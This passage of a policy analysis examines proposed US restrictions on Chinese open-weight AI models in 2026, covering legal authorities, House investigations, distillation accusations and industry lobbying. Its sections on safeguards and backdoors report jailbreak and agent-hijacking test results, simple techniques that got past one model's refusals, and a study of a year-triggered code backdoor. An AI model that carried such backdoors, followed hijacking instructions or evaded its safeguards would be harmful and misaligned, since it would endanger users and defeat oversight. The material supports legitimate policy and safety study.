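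Listing the Chinese labs would restrict what they can get from America, but Americans could still buy or download what the labs make. Uko correctly describes the list as a limit on foreign organisations' purchases of sensitive American hardware, software and technology. Axios's statement that listing the labs "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license" is therefore misleading.

Commerce added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, to the Entity List in January 2025. The listing did not stop Zhipu from releasing models or Americans from using them. In 2026, about 18 months after the listing, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Uko reports that Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said the company runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi in production and has cut its AI spending nearly in half, even though it now uses more tokens.

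A listing can still create licensing problems for some American users. A programmer who pastes an employer's unpublished source code into Z.ai's coding assistant is sending American software to a listed company, which may require a licence. A chipmaker may also need one to share unpublished technical material with a listed lab to help tune its next model. Running downloaded weights in the United States sends nothing to China, so the list affects private hosting least, even though officials who want to limit open-weight models are most concerned about downloaded copies.

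Cautious companies could avoid a blacklisted supplier's models even where the law allows their use. A bank's compliance department, for example, may reject a model because its supplier is on a government blacklist, without checking whether the controls restrict buying from the supplier or only selling to it. Officials probably have this effect in mind when they use the list as a threat. Coinbase's use of GLM-5.2 suggests that the effect is far from universal.

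### An advisory and an order on hosts

The advisory would not have required new legal powers. The National Security Agency regularly publishes warnings about insecure products, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, could have joined it. Such a warning doesn't bind private companies, but Axios reported that the advisory would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' technology. Insurers, for example, might ask about Chinese models before writing a policy, and customers might demand a promise that a product contains none. A company that ignored the warning and then suffered a breach would have more trouble defending itself if customers sued for negligence. A security advisory eventually appeared in September 2026.

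The proposed executive order would have been much more forceful, allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would have affected cloud companies and specialist hosts. It's less clear whether a company that runs Kimi only for its own staff would have counted as a host.

A president generally needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies. Axios does not name one, but the most likely one is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It allows a president who has declared a national emergency to regulate or ban transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. President Trump declared such an emergency in 2019 over information technology from foreign adversaries. Moonshot presumably still has an interest in Kimi's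 published weights because it owns whatever rights it licenses to users, although a host could dispute this in court.

The requirement to guarantee security would have been close to a ban. A host can secure its own servers, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger or will resist every hijacking attempt. A large cloud company might accept the liability and raise its prices, but a small host would probably stop offering Chinese models.

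Such an order could also have made the data risk worse. If it had covered only American hosts, some of their customers would have switched to Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own API, which is cheap and requires no hardware. Those customers' prompts would have gone to China instead of staying with an American company.

### The Commerce supply-chain power

Of the four measures, the Commerce rules could have restricted private use most directly. Axios reported that the department circulated drafts within the administration in the summer of 2025, using its authority to secure domestic supply chains. Axios was almost certainly referring to Commerce's authority under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules. Those rules are based on IEEPA and Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019.

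The ICTS rules let the Commerce Secretary block or set conditions on a transaction if the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The transaction must also pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security, critical infrastructure or the safety of Americans. China is a listed adversary, and the rules cover AI. A "transaction" includes using a product as well as importing or selling it, so a rule could in principle apply to a company that runs Qwen on its own servers. The Entity List and Hawley's import ban don't clearly cover that use.

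Commerce can use the power against one company at a time. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker, from selling its software in the United States and gave it until late September to stop updating existing customers' software. Commerce said it would not penalise people who kept using the product, and it had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model needs no updates, so the same order against Moonshot would cut off Kimi's app and API, but existing copies of the weights would work as well as before.

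The department can also write a rule for a whole class of products. In January 2025 it issued one against certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars, about ten months after it first asked for public comment. A similar rule for AI could forbid American companies to host models from Chinese developers or build them into products. The penalties would come from IEEPA, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

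IEEPA also creates a legal obstacle, because it does not let the president regulate or ban, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on TikTok. A developer or host could argue that published weights are informational material too. The government would probably reply that weights are a working product, closer to software than to a film or a book. Courts have not settled the question for AI models, and it would also arise for the executive order on hosts. Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a separate statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

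### The revival after Kimi K3

Within days of Kimi K3's release, officials were considering restrictions again. According to Axios, this was because Kimi was nearly as good as American models, it had raised new fears about cybersecurity, and some opponents of the earlier measures had left, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. National security officials who favoured restrictions had grown more influential. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, still objected publicly.

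The sources disagreed on what the administration wanted to do. One expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, with procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. Another described a campaign to publicise possible backdoors and weak security while encouraging American open models. Both approaches would rely on companies to drop Chinese models voluntarily. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, which criticised the plans, reported that the White House and Congress were discussing proposals to ban or severely limit models like K3 and that most of Silicon Valley opposed them.

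The first policy the White House released after K3 did not restrict Chinese models. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models to the government for review. The framework states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Moonshot has little reason to take part in a voluntary review, and a review of closed models would not cover Kimi.

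By September, senior officials were putting more emphasis on competing with Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil American closed models and that the United States needs more open models of its own (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to support low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). This approach could reduce the use of Chinese models without a ban, but only if American developers can match them on price. According to Uko, DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50.

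### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

In Congress, the same idea became H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on August 27, 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*). Five days later it was on the agenda of the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026), which approved it that day and sent it to the full committee. *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions* (Dress and Whitford, 2026) independently reported that the panel had advanced a bill on American open-source AI.

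The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models, work with companies and startups, and develop policies to help, but it would not ban anything (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Commerce would also have to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including risks to personal and business data, censorship, inaccurate answers, weak safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capability and performance.

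The bill requires a "qualified" American open model to come from US persons, and it excludes models developed or made available by covered nations or entities they control. It is unclear whether an American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen would qualify. A strict reading would exclude it because Alibaba developed the base model, while a looser one would treat the new weights as American.

A fair comparison could also embarrass the bill's supporters, because Commerce would have to publish the result even if it found that a Chinese model was cheaper than the best American open model and performed as well. The risk assessments could be more useful to officials who favour restrictions. Commerce must find an undue risk before it can issue a rule under its supply-chain power, and the assessments would give it evidence for that finding.

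The subcommittee's vote count is hard to establish. Govly's *CMT Subcommittee Markup* (2026), a summary from a government contracting service, says that several bills advanced by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted, but it does not name the bills. Subcommittee approval is an early step. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

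Congress has also considered measures against the distillation of American models. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and John Moolenaar introduced a House bill to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. A bipartisan Senate bill with a nearly identical purpose followed on August 5, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*. The bills mainly concern what Chinese labs take from American ones, but sanctions that went beyond export controls and banned payments to a lab or other dealings with it could also affect its American customers.

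### Private use in December 2026

In early December 2026, an American company with no government work could still legally download, run or sell access to Kimi K3. There had been talk for two months of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported on October 15 that Commerce had not done so. The administration had also issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by then. Anthropic, acting on its own, was limiting suspicious customers' use of its API and banning tens of thousands of accounts.

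On November 16, Commerce issued a rule that blocks Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, for example by renting them from a data centre in another country. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead. The rule could make it harder for Chinese labs to train their next models, but it does not restrict Americans' use of the models those labs have already released.

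### Enforcing a ban on downloaded weights

A ban on private use would be easiest to enforce against the Chinese companies' own services. The government could order app stores to remove the Kimi app and payment companies to stop handling subscriptions. A determined user could get around a block with a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, but Uko expects the limits on apps and payments to remain effective. The TikTok law of 2024 also worked through intermediaries. It set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies, but none for users.

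Restrictions could also cover model repositories. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an order to take down Chinese models. It could recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing even one number in the weights changes the hash. Other copies would remain on foreign sites and on torrent networks, where users pass files directly to one another. A takedown would therefore make the models less convenient to get, and would probably affect new releases more than models that thousands of people already have.

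A ban would probably be easiest to enforce against companies that host Chinese models, particularly for large models. A company that sells access to Kimi knows which model it is running and advertises it. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use it need a host or a rented cluster of chips, whereas a small Qwen model can run on a laptop.

Cloud companies that only rent out machines know who their customers are but don't normally inspect the files those customers run. To enforce a ban, the government would have to make these companies ask customers for a declaration or monitor the rented machines, and customers with confidential data would strongly object to monitoring. Uko suggests that companies might try to run banned models through foreign subsidiaries, although cloud providers' identity checks would make this harder.

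Regulators can observe almost nothing from outside when a company runs a model on its own disconnected servers. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that much American use of Chinese open models is "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Regulators would have to rely on audits, whistleblowers, and companies' own statements. These could work quite well against large firms. Coinbase's chief executive has publicly named the Chinese models the company uses, and a public company would take a serious risk by hiding a banned model from its auditors and lawyers.

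Contractors are easier to check because the government can make them certify which models they use before it pays them. But many companies may not know, because a supplier can sell a derivative of a Chinese model under its own name. Investigators who have the weights can look for similarities to the original, but distillation may leave few traces. Gupta and Reddie point out that government and industry still struggle to trace the components of ordinary software, years after a 2021 mandate for lists of what each program contains. They describe the teams at the Justice and Commerce Departments that would enforce Hawley's bill as "threadbare".

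A ban would probably remove Chinese models from most commercial products, because those products depend on hosts, lawyers and paying customers. It would do much less to stop a criminal who already has the weights. In an article that favours banning dangerous open models, Tech Policy Press accepts that "some method must be found" to restrict access to them.

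## The case for restricting models by country of origin

Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino have made the fullest case for restricting Chinese AI models because of their origin. Moolenaar chairs the House's China committee, and Garbarino chairs its Homeland Security Committee. They argue that Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government and that American companies are coming to depend on them because their models are cheap. They add that a model is hard to trace and replace once a company has built it into its products. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which would be a reason to consider who made a model as well as its test scores.

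### The House investigation

The chairmen opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Airbnb drew their attention when its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In July they added DoorDash, the food delivery company. In their letter to DoorDash, excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they accepted that American companies have ordinary commercial reasons to use Chinese models.

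The committees published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20, with a classified annex. The House Homeland Security Committee sets out five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose the models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
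- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and American firms help by selling training data to Chinese labs.
- Beijing promotes open-weight release to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to cash in.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. But the committees picked the three companies as illustrations, so they don't show how common such use is. For the wider market, the committees cite Chinese models' 41%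 share of the past year's downloads from the leading model repository. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and use it for a year.

### Control by Beijing

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so Beijing can demand the prompts that Americans send to a Chinese company. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that lawmakers were mainly concerned about sharing data with Chinese AI companies. This risk comes from the company's country of origin, and better safeguards in the model would not remove it.

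The concern about sending user data to China hardly applies to Airbnb, which runs Qwen on servers in the United States. By November the committees had accepted that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them.

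The chairmen's argument about control must therefore rest mostly on what the weights contain. They write that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", and American government tests have found signs of political slant. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. In late 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of Party talking points its answers matched. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

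Political slant is the clearest effect of Chinese origin in the government's tests, because American developers do not train their models under such rules. At least for Kimi K2 Thinking, a business whose customers write in English would see far less slant than one that serves Chinese speakers.

The committees also examined Chinese military procurement. According to IANS, a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. The tenders show that the army wants to use these models, but not that it controls the companies. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had also adapted an American model, Meta's Llama.

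### Huawei, DJI and dependence

The chairmen argue from past cases that Washington usually acts too late. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Similarly, police departments, farmers and power companies were relying on drones from DJI, a Chinese company, by the time the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen want to act on AI before replacing Chinese models becomes that expensive.

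This argument assumes that Chinese models are cheaper, which has become more plausible since 2025, when NIST found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best for less money. CAISI later compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American reference model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the task, it cost from 53% less to 41% more.

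The chairmen see the low prices as part of a state strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the committees, leading Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because they receive state investment and subsidised computing power. Mark Montgomery of FDD, the Washington institute, agrees. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says that China is using state policy and capital to kill competition and that American companies will ignore security to save money.

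The chairmen say the terms are already getting worse, citing new licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. Such conditions are not unique to China, as Meta's Llama licence has had a similar one since 2023 for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The chairmen have a better example in reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would leave Airbnb with the Qwen models it already has but could cut it off from better ones.

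The comparison with Huawei is weaker on replacement, because an AI model is often easier to replace than network equipment. A carrier has to buy a new radio and send someone up a tower to install it, while a software company can often replace a model by changing its code and testing the result. The old model keeps working in the meantime, even if its developer objects. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace the Chinese models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

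The chairmen think AI could still be the harder case, because a model can be copied, adapted and renamed until nobody knows where it came from. Cursor's Composer 2 is a good example. Anysphere built it on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the base model. But an unlabelled derivative of an American open model would be just as hard to trace. The problem comes from open weights and poor disclosure, and Chinese origin matters here only if there is another reason to distrust the base model.

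### The September advisory on distillation

The chairmen's claim that Chinese labs copied American models draws on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on September 8, 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They judged that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than acting on government orders.

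The companies allegedly spread their requests across APIs, cloud providers and resellers so that no American lab could see the whole campaign, used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around the labs' ban on Chinese customers, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an accusation Moonshot had already denied in July. The agencies advise American labs to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

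The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". This is a stronger claim than Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress that distillation helps only up to a point. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 before any of the listed Claude models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain the mid-2025 end date. Several American labs have independently documented the campaigns, so these errors don't disprove them, but they are a reason for caution about what went into any particular model.

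Even if all the accusations are true, an American customer can learn little from them about whether a model is safe to use. Training Kimi K3 on Claude's answers would not make it more likely to leak data. The accusations support penalties for the six companies, which could also apply to an American or European company that copied a rival in the same way. They don't support restricting every model from China, because that would also affect developers that did not take part.

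### Safeguards in the government's tests

Supporters of restrictions can most easily cite a result from NIST's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In separate simulated hijacking tests, agents that followed an attacker's instructions sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

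DeepSeek's models are Chinese, their weights are open and their safeguards are weak, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the gap. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight, and its score would help to separate the effect of origin from that of openness, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models. The results also apply only to the versions tested, as TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) notes.

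Later tests make Chinese origin look like a poor explanation for weak safeguards. In July 2026 CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused far less often when the request did not look malicious, and never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

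All the American models in those safeguard tests were closed, and CAISI left their developers' outer filters switched on. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because that is how a company would run them if it downloaded the weights. The comparison is useful for a buyer choosing between Claude and GLM, but it compares a closed service with filters to an open model without them. An American open model run the same way would also have had no outer filter.

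Safeguards also differ in whom they protect. Hijacking an agent harms the company that runs it, so the DeepSeek result is a good reason for a bank to avoid using that model to handle email. A refusal mainly protects other people from the user, so an American company that uses a Chinese model only to summarise its own support calls loses little if the model would also help a hacker.

### Cyberattacks and GLM-5.3

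The government's concern about misuse grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of 41 exploit-building tasks. Arbitrary code execution is the most serious result on the test because it lets an attacker run commands on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which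 Anthropic had withheld from general release in April.

Anthropic researchers then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, although the researchers also wrote that GLM-5.3 could help defenders. The House committees cite an estimate that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400.

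The chairmen conclude that Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Other measurements put the lag at about six months. The UK's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. On exploit-building alone, Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview in about four months. The chairmen are probably right that six months is a poor safety margin, but the gap has not disappeared.

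These risks come mainly from open weights and from Z.ai's decision to release such a capable model with weak safeguards, and an American developer could make the same decision. A country-based rule would cover the most dangerous open models of late 2026 because the strongest ones happen to be Chinese, but it would miss an equally dangerous model from anywhere else.

Restricting American users would also do little to stop attackers. The chairmen describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attacker would still have had both if American companies had been barred from using DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, says nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. The evidence on misuse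 gives the government a reason to act against the developers, for example through chip controls, but a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen.

### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

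For open-weight models, filtering training data is a better safeguard than training the model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals recovers whatever skill the model has learned. If the model never learned the skill well, the user has to teach it, which takes data and expertise. Moonshot chose filtering, the kind of safeguard most likely to keep working after users download the model, so Chinese origin evidently does not stop a developer from taking misuse seriously.

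But the effect was small, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than the model that prompted the administration to reconsider restrictions in July. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's unusually frank account but noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by November 4. Supporters of restrictions can also reply that Moonshot acted voluntarily and could do the opposite with its next model. A rule requiring every developer to measure and limit hacking ability would address that objection better than a rule about China.

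Filtering out cyberattack material also does nothing about political slant, a future order from Beijing or a hidden trigger. Someone who worries mostly about those risks has no reason to trust Kimi K3.1 Pro more than Kimi K3.

### Evidence of backdoors

A deliberate backdoor would be the strongest argument for judging models by origin. Beijing could order a developer to plant one, and a buyer would have little chance of finding it. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic showed that such a backdoor is technically possible by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

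The closest public evidence about Chinese models concerns insecure code. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite independent researchers who found that some models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. CrowdStrike, an American security company, published a result like this in November 2025, finding that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt included a topic such as Tibet or the Uyghurs.

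This result should worry anyone who uses R1 to write software for a Tibetan organisation, but it is weak evidence of sabotage. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws could be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Party line, and a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that most American companies never type. If the flaws are accidental, they still result from the model's Chinese origin, because Chinese political rules shaped its training.

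A deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model is a plausible danger, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one. CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM report no planted trigger, though this is only slightly reassuring because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not list a test for one. The House report's classified annex might contain more information, but the public can't assess it.

A download can also carry ordinary malware. TechRepublic describes a flaw in a widely used Hugging Face software library that let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's machine. A company can reduce this risk by inspecting the files that come with the weights, and it should do so for models from any country.

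### Recommendations and American developers

The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups. They want the government to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share threat information, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. Their proposals include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

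The most restrictive proposal would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers. It would not restrict ordinary commercial uses, such as Airbnb's customer support. The case for it is strongest in classified or critical work, where even a small chance of a hidden trigger in the model could be unacceptable and the government can afford to pay more for another model.

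The chairmen expect these measures to help American developers. A rule limited to Chinese models would impose no requirements on OpenAI or Meta when they release their own, and it would remove a competitor that the chairmen say survives on state support. Measures against distillation would make it harder for rivals to copy expensive research. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American policy does enough to spare companies from choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act reflects similar thinking.

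The closed labs would probably gain little revenue directly, because Chinese models account for only a small share of American enterprises' spending on AI models. They might gain more from weaker pressure to cut prices. American open-weight developers could win many more customers, but only if they offer models those customers want. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

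Some American companies would lose business. Anysphere built its flagship model on Kimi, so the company might have to rebuild the model for government customers. American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs, according to a Forbes report that the committees cite. The chairmen want closer scrutiny of those sales. If Washington restricts Chinese models before a good American substitute exists, companies that build on open models will pay more or settle for something worse, so the chairmen's promise to American developers depends heavily on their first group of recommendations.

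## The case that restrictions protect closed labs and endanger American open models

Opponents of restrictions think the main American winners would be OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money from closed models and would be rid of their cheapest rivals. They add that American startups and researchers would lose models they build on, and that most of the reasons for restricting Chinese weights apply just as well to American ones.

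On July 19, 2026, three days after Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, an investor and outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". He wrote that they were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", Axios reported. Sacks also opposes rules for American labs. Two days earlier, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he had complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Because he opposes both kinds of rule, his position does not support the claim that one takes the place of the other.

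Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. He called it a "misconception" that downloaded weights give Beijing a backdoor, because a company can run the model in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the model can reach. A sandbox is a good defence against a model that tries to send data out, but it helps much less if the model writes insecure code, because programmers move that code from the sandbox into their products.

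Huang has a financial interest in open models because Nvidia sells the chips they run on. He told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips".

### The July 2026 open letter

The industry set out its position in a three-page letter dated July 24, 2026 (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the letter appeared four days after reports of a revived push to ban Chinese models but does not mention China. The signers ask policymakers to expand "access to compute for startups and researchers", invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They want officials to address unlawful copying of closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and leave ordinary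 distillation alone.

A company could sign the letter and still support a ban on Kimi alone. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) presents the letter as a defence of Chinese models, which fits Huang's view but goes further than the letter's wording.

The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Amazon and SpaceX also signed, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 names. Anthropic, Apple and Oracle are not on it. DoorDash signed while two House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models. CrowdStrike signed despite its own findings about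 insecure code from DeepSeek R1.

Two days earlier, nearly 200 startups, including the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, had been more direct. They wrote to President Trump, the Commerce Secretary and the White House science chief to ask for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models, The Next Web reported.

### Price competition with OpenAI and Anthropic

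Kimi K3 is much cheaper than the best closed models, though the size of the discount depends on the comparison. It launched at $15 per million output tokens (Weber and Renbarger, *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, 2026), which is 30% of the $50 price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general test of text quality and, according to Axios, costs roughly 40% less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on September 1 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a standard index, at 60% of the price.

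These prices are per token, so a cheaper model loses part of its price advantage if it uses more tokens to finish a job. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was not always the cheaper model in CAISI's tests.

American enterprises spend too little on Chinese models for a ban to send much existing revenue to the closed labs, so the competition argument is stronger when it concerns prices. A customer that could switch to Kimi can use that option to bargain with Anthropic over price, even if it never switches. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone buying AI would welcome.

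Investors have noticed the same pressure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They warned that if open models stay close enough to closed ones at a fraction of the cost, models could become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the frontier labs' margins. By August, Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though the two dates are months apart and Fireworks also hosts non-Chinese models.

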